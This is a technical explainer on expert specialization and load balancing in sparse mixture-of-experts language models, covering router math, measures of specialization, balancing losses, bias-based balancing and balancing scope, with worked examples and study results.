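# Expert specialization in sparse mixture-of-experts models under load balancing

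## How a mixture-of-experts layer works and what specialization can mean

A sparse mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that uses only some of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on each piece of input. Most language models of this kind are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words), pass each token through a stack of layers and then predict the next token. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer consists of many parallel networks, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. Developers can therefore give a model a very large number of parameters without the computation needed to use all of them on every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token.

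Researchers disagree about whether experts divide work by subject, with one network handling biology, another code and another French, as the word "expert" suggests. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a split between studies that find experts tied to particular subjects and studies that trace routing mainly to the identity of the token or to syntax. The question matters in practice because, if a model's knowledge of a subject were stored in a few experts, deleting those experts would delete the knowledge. Part of the disagreement arises because "specialize" can mean several different things.

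### From one feed-forward network to many

At every layer of a transformer, each token has a hidden state, which is a vector that represents the token in its context. An attention step first moves information between tokens. A feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. In its simplest form, the network multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The layer then adds the output back to the hidden state. Feed-forward networks hold most of a large model's parameters. *A Survey on Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (Cai, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) puts their share at 90% in PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters.

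A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this single network with N experts, E₁ to E_N, which have the same shape but separate weights. The router is usually one matrix, W, with a row for each expert. For a hidden state x it computes a score for every expert:

r(x) = Wx

Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest scores and drops the others. A softmax function then turns the surviving scores into positive weights that add up to 1, where the sum in the denominator runs over the selected experts only:

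gᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

As an example, suppose a layer has four experts, k = 2, and a toy hidden state of two numbers, x = (1, 2). Each expert's score is the dot product of its router row with x. Expert 2's row is (0, 1), so its score is 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.

| Expert | Router row | Score | Selected | Weight | Expert's output |
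|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.5) | 0 | no | – | – |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | yes | 0.73 | (2, 0) |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −1 | no | – | – |
| 4 | (−1, 1) | 1 | yes | 0.27 | (−1, 3) |

Since exp(2) = 7.39 and exp(1) = 2.72, the weights are 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 and 2.72 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.27. The output is 0.73 × (2, 0) + 0.27 × (−1, 3) = (1.19, 0.81), and adding it to x gives a new hidden state of (2.19, 2.81). The layer does not run experts 1 and 3 on this token.

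Models differ in how they turn router scores into weights. Some apply the softmax to all N scores before selecting experts, which would give experts 2 and 4 weights of 0.64 and 0.24 in this example unless the model rescales them. DeepSeek-V4 passes the router's raw scores through the square root of a softplus, a smooth function that is always positive. Both functions increase with the raw score, so these choices change the weights but not the ranking of the experts.

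### Total and active parameters

Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, illustrates the difference between total and active parameters. It has 32 layers with eight experts each, and each layer selects two experts per token (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024, *Mixtral of Experts*). Each expert consists of three matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 numbers, or 176 million parameters. All 256 experts together have 45.1 billion parameters, and the rest of the model, mostly attention, adds about 1.6 billion, which gives the reported total of 47 billion. Each token passes through 64 experts, which together contain 11.3 billion parameters, and through the same 1.6 billion, so the active count is 13 billion. The name "8x7B" is misleading because the model copies only the feed-forward part of a 7-billion-parameter design eight times.

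Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, generalizes this into a rule of thumb that the number of active parameters is roughly the number every token uses plus k/N of those in the routed experts, which run only when the router selects them. Some models add shared experts, which process every token, so all their parameters count as active.

Computation per token depends on the number of active parameters, but memory depends on the total. The router chooses experts separately for each token at each layer, and it can't choose until the hidden state reaches that layer. Any expert may be needed at short notice, so loading it from slower storage would delay the model. A server also processes many tokens at once, which together soon use most of the experts. Mixtral therefore needs as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but as much memory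 as a 47-billion-parameter one. This is one reason for the interest in removing experts altogether.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of dividing a task among experts predates the transformer. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991), Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues trained several small networks together with a gating network, the forerunner of the router. The system learned to split a vowel-recognition problem into parts that very simple experts could solve.

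Jacobs and colleagues' main change was to make the experts compete. Earlier systems compared the correct answer with a blend of all the experts' outputs, so each expert learned to cancel whatever error the others left, and many experts ended up working on every case. Jacobs and colleagues instead compared each expert's own answer with the correct one. An expert gained responsibility for a case if it did better than the weighted average and lost responsibility if it did worse. They tested this on recordings of 75 people speaking four vowels, which formed two easily confused pairs. Different experts came to handle different pairs, but in every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with almost no share of any case.

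All the experts in that system still ran on every input. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) ran only the k highest-scoring experts, and built language and translation models with thousands of experts and up to 137 billion parameters. They placed the mixture-of-experts layer between LSTM layers, a recurrent design that preceded the transformer in language modelling. With four experts active and nearly constant computation per input, increasing the number of experts from 4 to 4,096 lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 45.0 to 34.1. They found that favoured experts train faster and so attract still more inputs, which is why such models need load balancing.

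Shazeer and colleagues described their experts as highly specialized by syntax and meaning. In a translation model, for example, one expert's highest-weighted inputs included the article "a" in phrases such as "plays a central". The evidence was a list of the contexts in which the router gave an expert the most weight. Such a list shows which inputs the expert receives, but not what the model would lose without that expert.

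### Three claims behind one word

Saying that an expert specializes in biology can mean three things. It can mean a *routing preference*, where the router selects the expert more often for biology than for other text. It can mean *functional necessity*, where the model gets worse at biology when the expert is disabled. In the strongest sense, it means *exclusive storage*, where the model's biology knowledge is stored in that expert and the model can neither express nor easily recover it without the expert.

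An expert can show a strong routing preference for a subject even if the model hardly needs that expert to answer questions on it. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 80% of a set of biology questions correctly, and expert A processes 40% of biology tokens but only 10% of all tokens. If an engineer disables A, the router sends A's tokens to the next-ranked experts. Those experts also processed plenty of similar text during training, so the biology score falls only to 79%.

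The engineer restores A and disables expert B. The biology score drops to 50% while history stays at 75%, so B is functionally necessary for biology. The engineer then briefly trains the damaged model on a few hundred biology sentences that contain none of the tested facts, and the biology score recovers to 78%. The facts had therefore survived elsewhere in the model. If B had been their only store, the score would have stayed low until the model was retrained on them. Perhaps B converted technical terms into a form that later layers use to look facts up.

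An expert can also be necessary for a subject without processing that subject more often than others. It may process every subject equally often but do something that only biology depends on, which would not show up in routing frequencies.

### How researchers measure specialization

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) point out in *MoE Routing Testbed* that no measure of specialization is widely accepted. Most studies use some version of at least one of four measures.

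The simplest measure is an expert's share of a domain's tokens, where a domain is a subject or source of text such as biology or code. *OLMoE* (2024), which introduced an open model with 64 experts per layer, counts the domain's tokens for which the expert is among the k selected, then divides by the domain's total. If routing ignored the input and used the experts evenly, each share would be k/N, which is 12.5% in OLMoE, where eight experts are selected, and 25% in Mixtral. Actual use is uneven, so an expert that receives many tokens overall can exceed that baseline in every domain. It is better to compare the share with the expert's base rate, its share of all tokens in that layer, as *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues. In the invented case, expert A receives 40% of biology tokens and 10% of all tokens, four times its base rate.

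An expert with a fourfold preference for biology can still process mostly other text. If biology makes up 5% of all text, only a fifth of expert A's tokens are biology. Falke and colleagues measure "routing purity", the fraction of an expert's tokens that come from its most common domain, averaged over experts. They trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages so that no domain could dominate the score through size alone.

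Counting how often each expert is selected also treats all selected experts alike, although their weights differ. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeekMoE, which selects six routed experts per token, and found that keeping only the top-weighted one raised perplexity by about 5%. The other five added little to the prediction, even though they counted as selected.

Mutual information condenses the routing of a whole layer into one number. It measures how much knowing the selected expert, e, reduces uncertainty about the domain, d:

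I(E; D) = Σ p(e, d) log [ p(e, d) / (p(e) p(d)) ]

*Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) gives every domain equal weight and divides the result by the uncertainty about the domain. A value of 0 means that all domains use the experts in the same proportions, and 1 means that the selected expert identifies the domain with certainty. Suppose a layer has two experts, with 75% of biology tokens going to one and 75% of history tokens going to the other. The normalized value is only 0.19, although someone who guessed the domain from the expert would be right 75% of the time. Each expert also carries exactly half the load, so routing can be balanced across all text and still differ clearly between domains.

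Small samples show some mutual information by chance, so a study needs to estimate how much. *A Declarative-Procedural Perspective on Expert Routing in Bilingual Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) applies the measure to linguistic categories and checks its values with a permutation test on sentences. Such a test reshuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data.

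Researchers also rank the experts for each domain and count how many of the top m experts two domains share. *PreMoE* (2025) did this for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 256 routed experts per layer. Domains shared 80–86% of their top 128 experts, 28–42% of their top 16 and 4–16% of their top 2. *Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) likewise found that overlap grows with list length, and that it is higher in the lower layers. Some of that growth is due to chance, because two random lists of m experts out of N share a fraction m/N on average. For DeepSeek-R1, this is 50% for the top 128, 6% for the top 16 and just under 1% for the top 2, so even the top two experts overlap across domains more than chance would predict.

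A low overlap between domains is hard to interpret without knowing how much two samples from the *same* domain overlap. Zhou and colleagues measured both for individual neurons inside the experts of six models. Among the top 6.25% of neurons, samples from the same domain shared 58–74%, while samples from different domains shared 15–24%.

Shares, mutual information and overlap can establish only a routing preference, not its cause. Biology texts contain different words from history texts, so a router that responded only to individual words would still appear to sort by subject. *OLMoE* concludes that an expert with a 0% share of a domain can be removed without affecting performance there. This is true because an expert that never runs on a domain contributes nothing to it. The conclusion does not extend to experts with a small share, which may matter a great deal on the few tokens they process.

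Testing whether an expert is functionally necessary requires ablation, which means disabling the expert and measuring the damage. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) replace one expert's output with zero and record the change in loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. Other designs block the expert at the router, so that another takes its place. The two methods can give different results. In the worked example, zeroing expert 2 removes the main contribution and leaves expert 4's weight at 0.27. Blocking expert 2 brings in expert 1 and raises expert 4's weight to 0.73. With either method, supporting a claim about biology requires comparing the damage there with the damage to other subjects, and with the damage from disabling other experts that the model uses equally often.

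Engmann and colleagues used ablation to test whether routing statistics predict which experts matter. At 200 token positions in each of five layers, they disabled the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic such as frequency of use, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the losses. None of the four statistics reliably predicted which removal would cause the larger loss in any of the three models. This is direct evidence against inferring an expert's importance from routing statistics, but each ablation removed only one expert at a single position in general Wikipedia text. The study did not test whether a domain depends on its most-used experts as a group. Single experts can matter on particular inputs. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), zeroing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with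 a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

Researchers can also force an expert to run by raising its router score. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) did this for the experts that Chinese religious words use most. After neutral prompts, English religious words became about seven times as probable as when the scores of randomly chosen experts were raised instead. Those experts can evidently push a prediction towards religion, but only disabling them can show whether the model needs them to discuss it.

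Ablation alone cannot establish exclusive storage, since expert B in the invented case would pass any ablation test. Researchers must also try to recover the knowledge, using different prompts or brief retraining on text that omits the facts in question. The knowledge must stay missing while the model's other abilities remain intact.

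## How routers are kept balanced

Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, a failure researchers call router collapse. Most developers prevent it by adding a balancing loss to the training objective or by adjusting the scores the router uses to select experts. Both methods sometimes send a token to an expert the router would not otherwise have chosen, so they can affect what the experts learn.

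### How a router collapses

At the start of training, the experts have random weights and none is better than another. The router's weights are also random, so by chance it scores some experts slightly higher than others on many tokens. It selects those experts more often, and they get more training because each expert is trained only on the tokens it processes. They become better at processing those tokens. Using them then improves the model's predictions, so training also raises their router scores on similar tokens, which brings them more tokens and updates.

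Expert 3 has barely changed from its random starting point. Sending a token there would make the prediction worse, so the ordinary training objective doesn't train the router to select it. If the layer applies the softmax only to the selected experts, the router row for an expert that is never selected gets no update either, so this objective can't directly make that expert more likely to be selected.

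In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained models of 2.25 billion parameters without balancing to measure how unevenly the routers used experts. The models had 16, 32 or 64 experts per layer and routed each token to an eighth of them. An expert counted as dead if it received less than 1% of an even share of tokens, and as under-trained if it received less than 25%. With 16 experts, 5–7% were dead and 38–41% were under-trained (including the dead ones). With 64 experts, 16–24% were dead and 45–56% were under-trained. In one of the 64-expert models, the busiest expert in a layer processed 89% of all tokens on average, compared with 12.5% under even use.

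### Unused capacity and idle hardware

One reason to prevent collapse is that rarely used experts take up memory but contribute little to the model's predictions. This waste does not always hurt performance early in training. Hou and Yurtsever's unbalanced 64-expert models reached perplexities of 3.23 to 3.30, almost the same as the balanced models' 3.21 to 3.31. However, each run used only about a billion tokens, and each setting had only one unbalanced run, so the results are weak evidence about long training runs, where extra parameters are more useful.

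The other reason is speed. Developers of large models spread a layer's experts over many processors, and the layer finishes only when the busiest processor does. Suppose four processors hold one expert each and 1,000 tokens arrive. If the tokens are split evenly, each processor handles 250. If one expert receives 700 and the others 100 each, the layer takes 2.8 times as long, and three processors are idle for most of that time. Lewis, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *BASE Layers*, add that an overloaded processor can run out of memory. Some earlier systems therefore capped the number of tokens per expert and let the layer skip any tokens above the cap.

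Slow computation and under-trained experts can occur separately. Hardware runs efficiently only when the load is even in every computation step, while training all the experts requires only that each one gets enough tokens over time. When Hou and Yurtsever made one balancing method far too aggressive, a single expert received every token in some steps. That model would have run slowly, but the overloaded expert kept changing, so none was under-trained over 2,000 steps.

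Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, point out that load balancing controls how many tokens an expert receives but not how well it processes them. An expert that gets its share of tokens may still do badly on those for which it was the router's third or fourth choice.

### The balancing loss

The most common remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

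L = αN Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

Here N is the number of experts and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the router selects k experts for each of T tokens, fᵢ is the fraction of the kT selections that go to expert i. Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i over the same tokens, after a softmax over all N scores. Both fᵢ and Pᵢ sum to 1 across the experts.

If the router uses all experts evenly, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/N, and the sum multiplied by N equals 1. Now take four experts with one selected per token, and let f = P = (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Leaving out α, the penalty is

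4 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 4 × 0.52 = 2.08

Training reduces this penalty only through Pᵢ, which changes smoothly with the router's weights. A tiny change in those weights usually leaves every selection the same, so fᵢ, which comes from counting selections, has a gradient of zero. Training therefore treats fᵢ as a constant, and the slope of the penalty with respect to Pᵢ is αNfᵢ. In the example, this slope is 2.8α for expert 1 and 0.4α for each of the others, so moving probability from expert 1 to the others reduces the penalty.

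The effect on a single token follows from the softmax. If the router gives expert i a probability of sᵢ on that token, the gradient on the expert's score is

(α/T) sᵢ (Nfᵢ − Σⱼ sⱼNfⱼ)

For a token with probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum over j is again 2.08. The gradient is (α/T) × 0.7 × (2.8 − 2.08) = 0.504α/T for expert 1 and (α/T) × 0.1 × (0.4 − 2.08) = −0.168α/T for each of the others. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers expert 1's score and raises each of the others by a third as much. The size of this change depends on how busy expert 1 is and the probability the router gives it, not on whether it is the best expert for the token, which is why balancing can conflict with specialization.

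The penalty can be low even when expert use is unbalanced. If the router gives expert 1 a probability of 0.28 and the other three 0.24 each for every token, all tokens go to expert 1, yet the penalty is only 4 × 0.28 = 1.12. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, measure balance directly with "maximal violation", the busiest expert's excess over an even share, divided by that share. It is 0 for even use and 1.8 in the example where expert 1 receives 70% of tokens.

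The strength α is hard to choose. Hou and Yurtsever varied it in a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active:

| α | Dead experts | Under-trained experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 15.1% | 44.7% |
| 0.0001 | 16.2% | 43.3% |
| 0.001 | 3.6% | 24.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

Perplexity was lowest at an α of 0.0001, where the router had largely collapsed, and rose only mildly at higher values. The harm from stronger balancing was clearer when Hou and Yurtsever took OLMoE, already trained on varied text, and trained it further on code. Raising α from 0.01 to 4 cut the maximal violation from 4.43 to 0.23, but it also raised perplexity on the earlier kinds of text from 7.21 to 8.38 and lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 49% to 41%.

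Hou and Yurtsever explain why some imbalance persists at any weight α on the balancing loss. The loss pushes the router toward balance in proportion to the current imbalance. If the prediction objective steadily favours an expert, training settles where the two pushes cancel, which requires some imbalance to remain. Doubling α roughly halves this imbalance but never removes it.

OLMoE's saved checkpoints show how balance develops under such a loss. *Three Phases of Expert Routing* (Mouzouni, 2026) measured the entropy of routing at 20 points in training, on a scale where 1 means even use. It rose from 0.923 at step 5,000 to 0.974 at step 35,000, reached 0.980 by step 200,000 and ended at 0.974 after 1.22 million steps. Mouzouni interprets the late decline as a trade-off between balance and sending tokens to better-suited experts. The main evidence is a fitted parameter for the pressure towards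 balance, which fell from 26.6 at step 400,000 to 8.5 at the end. This trade-off is much less well supported than the early rise, because the underlying model of routing did not apply to six of the 16 layers, most checkpoints were tested on only 50 short texts, and measured use stayed almost even throughout.

### Balancing with an adjustable bias

Wang and colleagues proposed a method that leaves the training objective alone. Each expert has a bias, bᵢ, which starts at zero. The router selects the k experts with the highest values of sᵢ + bᵢ, where sᵢ is the expert's ordinary score after a sigmoid or softmax. After each training batch, the method counts the tokens that each expert received, cᵢ, compares the count with the average, c̄, and updates the bias:

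bᵢ ← bᵢ + u · sign(c̄ − cᵢ)

The bias of an expert with too many tokens falls by a fixed amount, u, and the bias of an expert with too few rises by the same amount. Wang and colleagues found that u = 0.001 worked well. A value of 0.0001 balanced the load slowly early in training, and 0.01 made the biases fluctuate later.

Suppose the router selects one expert per token, and a token scores 0.62 for expert 1 and 0.60 for expert 2. If expert 1 is overloaded and expert 2 underused, the gap of 0.02 shrinks by 0.002 per batch, so after eleven batches the router selects expert 2 for such a token. Tokens that score much higher for expert 1 still go there. The first tokens to move are those whose scores for the two experts are closest.

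The bias affects only which experts the router selects. Once the router has selected expert 2, the layer multiplies that expert's output by its original score of 0.60, without the bias. The bias reflects how busy an expert has been across the whole batch, not how useful it is for this token. Adding it to the output weight would amplify the outputs of underused experts on every token they process and change the layer's output each time the bias changed. The bias also receives no gradient, so the balancing rule does not directly change the router's weights.

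If an expert stays underused, its bias keeps growing until the router selects it more often, whereas the push from a balancing loss does not accumulate. In Wang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter model, the maximal violation over a validation set was 0.04, compared with 0.72 for a model trained with a balancing loss at α = 0.001. Perplexity was also slightly lower, at 9.50 compared with 9.56. Results were similar for a 3-billion-parameter model.

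DeepSeek (2024) adopted the method for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and 256 routed experts per layer. It used u = 0.001 for the first 14.3 trillion training tokens and froze the biases for the last 500 billion. It also kept a small balancing loss, with fᵢ and Pᵢ calculated separately for each sequence of text. This loss guards against extreme cases in which one sequence relies on very few experts even though the biases balance the whole batch. Its α was 0.0001, a hundredth of the value used for OLMoE.

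The evidence that the bias improves models is weaker than the evidence that it balances them. In DeepSeek's test with a 229-billion-parameter model, replacing the balancing losses with biases raised scores on most benchmarks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 70.7% to 74.5%, but the MMLU score fell from 68.3% to 67.2%. In smaller models, a balancing loss calculated over the whole batch did as well as the bias, so the gain may come from the balancing scope, the set of tokens over which even use is measured.

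Teng and colleagues found the opposite. Their 10.3-billion-parameter model averaged 64.3% on seven benchmarks with the bias and 66.3% with a standard balancing loss. They used u = 0.01 there, the rate that Wang and colleagues had found too high. But they also tried 0.001 in a smaller model, and the bias trailed by more, 50.8% to 54.0%.

### Giving every expert the same number of tokens

Lewis and colleagues' BASE layers enforce equal loads during training. An algorithm assigns each token to one expert, giving every expert the same number of tokens, and looks for the assignment with the highest total score. Suppose two experts must share four tokens, whose scores for expert 1 exceed their scores for expert 2 by 3, 2, 1 and −1. The best equal split sends the first two tokens to expert 1 and the last two to expert 2, although the third token has a higher score for expert 1.

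Subtracting 1.5 from all of expert 1's scores would produce the same split, so this method closely resembles bias-based balancing. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) analyses the bias update as a way to solve an assignment problem by taking a single step per training batch, which needs little computation. BASE layers instead solve the problem from scratch for each batch, using an auction algorithm.

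To save time, each processor solves the assignment problem for its own share of the tokens. Neighbouring tokens usually come from the same domain, so splitting one document equally would force that domain onto every expert. Lewis and colleagues therefore shuffle the tokens randomly among processors first. Their model matched one that used a balancing loss and two experts per token. It also reached a lower perplexity than Switch, an earlier design that uses a balancing loss and one expert per token. BASE layers need no α, but solving the assignment problem takes extra computation.

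In expert-choice routing, experts select tokens rather than the reverse. Each expert takes a fixed number of the tokens in a group with the highest scores for that expert, so the loads are equal by construction. The number of experts per token can vary.

Both methods cause a problem in language models, which must predict each token from earlier ones only. Whether a token goes to an expert depends on the other tokens competing for that expert, and some of these come later in the text, so the assignment can carry information about tokens the model is supposed to predict. After training, BASE layers avoid this by sending each token to its highest-scoring expert, without enforcing equal loads.

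Wang and colleagues calculated how much information about later tokens could leak through expert-choice routing. In a model with nine such layers, 16 experts per layer and an average of two experts per token, the assignments can carry more than 50 bits per token. About 15 bits are enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of 32,000. They then trained a 2-billion-parameter model in which experts chose from groups of either 8,192 or 512 tokens. With the smaller groups, where the leak is easier to exploit, the loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. Shuffling the tokens before grouping them removed the drop, which is good evidence that the model was using later tokens to predict earlier ones.

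### What balancing does to domain routing

Balancing need not reduce specialization, because routing can be even overall and still differ between domains. But *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026) describes a trade-off in which strong balancing suppresses specialization. Hou and Yurtsever tested this by measuring how much information about a text's domain remained in the routing under each method.

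The researchers continued training the released OLMoE model, which has 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some copies on a mixture of six domains and then on code, and others only on code. They compared no balancing, a balancing loss, Wang and colleagues' bias, and their own variant of that bias, which changes each bias in proportion to the expert's excess or shortfall in load instead of by a fixed step.

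The probe ran each model on 256 passages of 4,096 tokens from each of seven domains, the six in the mixture plus code. It measured the mutual information between the domain and the selected expert, averaged over 16 layers, which can be at most ln 7, or about 1.95. The released model scored 0.141, about 7% of the maximum. Randomly reassigning the domain labels gave 0.0007, so the signal was weak but well above chance.

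The table shows the results after training on the mixture and, separately, after going straight to code. Maximal violation is measured on the text each model had just trained on, and the information is measured across all seven domains.

| Method | Mixture: maximal violation | Mixture: information | Code: maximal violation | Code: information | Code: information with bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
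| No balancing | 0.91 | 0.146 | 5.79 | 0.137 | – |
| Balancing loss, α = 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.135 | 4.29 | 0.110 | – |
| Bias, fixed step | 0.34 | 0.145 | 0.46 | 0.074 | 0.110 |
| Bias, proportional step | 0.07 | 0.145 | 0.11 | 0.074 | 0.111 |

On the mixture, the two bias-based methods balanced the load far better than the balancing loss and kept almost all of the domain information. Before α was raised, the loss barely improved balance and removed more information than they did. Raising α to 0.08 and then to 0.4 improved balance but removed more information each time, and even at 0.4 the routing was less balanced than with either bias-based method.

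When the training text was all code, however, both bias-based methods lost nearly half of the domain information. The balancing loss at α = 0.01 kept more, but it left the load very uneven. About half of the reduction under the bias-based methods was unavoidable, because using the experts evenly on code alone means spreading code over all of them, which leaves code with no experts of its own. The rest arose because the same biases also made the other six domains use the experts more similarly.

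Hou and Yurtsever then set the biases to zero and ran the probe again. This recovered more than half of the lost information, so the router's weights had kept much of its domain preference. In the models that had switched directly to code, perplexity also improved, by 0.9% on code and 2.6% on the earlier mixture, which suggests that the experts worked better with the router's own choices. But the load became very uneven again. The bias-based methods had also caused more forgetting during training on code. Models trained with them scored 46% on MMLU, compared with 49% for the balancing loss and 50% for no balancing.

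These results come from one model, originally trained with a balancing loss, so they do not show how much domain routing would develop in a model balanced with a bias from the start. They also show which experts the router prefers for a domain, not whether the model needs those experts to handle it. Still, the result on code points to a more general constraint, which is that using the experts evenly within any set of tokens from a single domain, including one document, requires spreading that domain over all of them.

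## Balancing within each sequence or across the whole batch

Balancing can apply to a single sequence of text, a micro-batch (the handful of sequences that one processor handles at a time), or the whole training batch. This choice determines whether balancing hinders domain specialization or allows it.

### The same routing under two scopes

Suppose a layer has four experts and selects one per token. The router sends half the tokens in a code sequence to expert 1 and half to expert 2, and it splits a prose sequence of the same length evenly between experts 3 and 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the router's average probabilities, P, equal the fractions of tokens sent to each expert, f.

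For the code sequence, f = P = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so the balancing loss without its weight α is

4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2

The prose sequence also gives 2, so the average of the two losses is 2. Over both sequences together, each expert receives a quarter of the tokens, and the loss is

4 × (4 × 0.25 × 0.25) = 1

This is the value for perfectly even use, although the routing has not changed.

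The router also trains differently under the two scopes. Suppose it gives a code token probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 for experts 1 to 4. When the loss covers only the code sequence, experts 1 and 2 each carry twice an even share and experts 3 and 4 carry nothing. Without the constant factor α/T, the gradient on the token's scores is 0.45 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.09 for experts 1 and 2, and 0.05 × (0 − 1.8) = −0.09 for experts 3 and 4. The loss therefore pushes code towards the experts that handle prose. When the loss covers both sequences, every expert carries an even share and all four gradients are zero, so the router can keep code and prose apart.

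Narrow scope still allows some kinds of specialization. Suppose instead that one expert handles punctuation, another nouns, another verbs and the last everything else, and that each group makes up a quarter of every sequence. The loss is then 1 under either scope. Balancing within sequences penalizes differences between sequences, but not differences between the tokens inside a sequence.

### How narrow scope became the default

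*Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most open-source training frameworks calculated the balancing loss on each micro-batch and then averaged the results. A micro-batch in a large training run usually contains only a few sequences, often all from one domain, so the loss pushed the router to spread each domain over all the experts, even though the full batch might contain hundreds of sequences from many domains. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why earlier studies of mixture-of-experts models mostly found token-level routing patterns.

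Their remedy is to measure f over the whole batch. Processors don't need to exchange the probabilities for every token, because the loss is linear in P. If f̄ᵢ is expert i's share of selections in the whole batch, and Pᵢʲ is its average probability on processor j of M, then

(1/M) Σⱼ N Σᵢ f̄ᵢPᵢʲ = N Σᵢ f̄ᵢP̄ᵢ

The right-hand side is the loss for the whole batch. Each processor can calculate its own part once it has f̄, so the processors need to share only one count per expert in each layer.

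A small cluster can't process a large batch all at once, so it works through the batch in several rounds and updates the weights after the last one. For this case, Qiu and colleagues add a buffer that accumulates the counts across rounds and resets after each update. The result is an approximation because the earlier rounds use counts from only part of the batch.

### Results for three model sizes

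Qiu and colleagues trained models with 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. The smallest had 64 experts per layer and the other two had 160. The table compares narrow and wide balancing scopes, measured in sequences. Perplexity is averaged over held-out text from several domains, and the last two columns give accuracy in percent.

| Model | Training tokens | Scope | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
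| 3.4B | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 | 13.57 |
| 3.4B | 120 billion | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 | 15.31 |
| 3.4B | 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 48.97 | 21.30 |
| 3.4B | 400 billion | 512 | 7.198 | 49.84 | 25.40 |
| 15B | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 | 48.07 |
| 15B | 400 billion | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 | 54.28 |
| 43B | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 | 42.08 |
| 43B | 120 billion | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.30 | 46.32 |

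Wide scope improved all three measures in every comparison. The perplexity results are more reliable than the large gains on GSM8K. A 3.4-billion-parameter model with a scope of 128 scored 28.81% on GSM8K, more than three points above the model with a scope of 512, although its perplexity was slightly worse. The 15-billion-parameter model did not improve on C-Eval, a Chinese test of general knowledge, scoring 64.4% with narrow scope and 64.3% with wide scope.

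Most of the benefit came from widening the balancing scope moderately. In the smallest model, perplexity fell by 0.185 as the scope grew from 2 sequences to 512, but it improved more slowly after 128. Qiu and colleagues also tried using six experts per token instead of four while keeping the scope narrow. This increased the experts' computation by half but helped less than widening the scope from 2 sequences to 8.

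Routing changed along with performance. If all experts were used equally, each would have a selection frequency of at most about 0.07 in any of these models. Under narrow scope, the router used most experts about equally often on English literature. A few experts were somewhat busier on code and mathematics, but none had a selection frequency above 0.15. Under wide scope, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Chinese law, Chinese literature and Chinese instructions shared many of their busiest experts, and few of these were among the busiest for code. General English instructions had fewer strongly preferred experts.

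The router also gave the selected experts higher total scores when load was balanced across the whole batch. The balancing loss pushes scores towards uniformity, while the prediction objective pushes them apart, so Qiu and colleagues conclude that balancing across the batch aligns routing better with prediction. However, their evidence on specialization shows only that the router more strongly prefers certain experts for each domain, since they did not disable those experts to test whether performance in the domain depended on them.

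### More tokens or more varied tokens

A balancing loss computed across the whole batch covers more varied text than one computed within each sequence. It also covers more tokens, which makes the estimate of each expert's use less noisy. Either difference might improve training.

To separate the effect of token variety from that of sample size, Qiu and colleagues collected the routing decisions from all processors and drew a random sample of tokens from the whole batch. The sample was only as large as one micro-batch but had the variety of the whole batch.

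| Tokens used to measure f | Perplexity, 120 billion training tokens | Perplexity, 400 billion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One micro-batch | 8.167 | 7.383 |
| Random sample of the same size | 8.041 | 7.214 |
| Whole batch | 8.038 | 7.198 |

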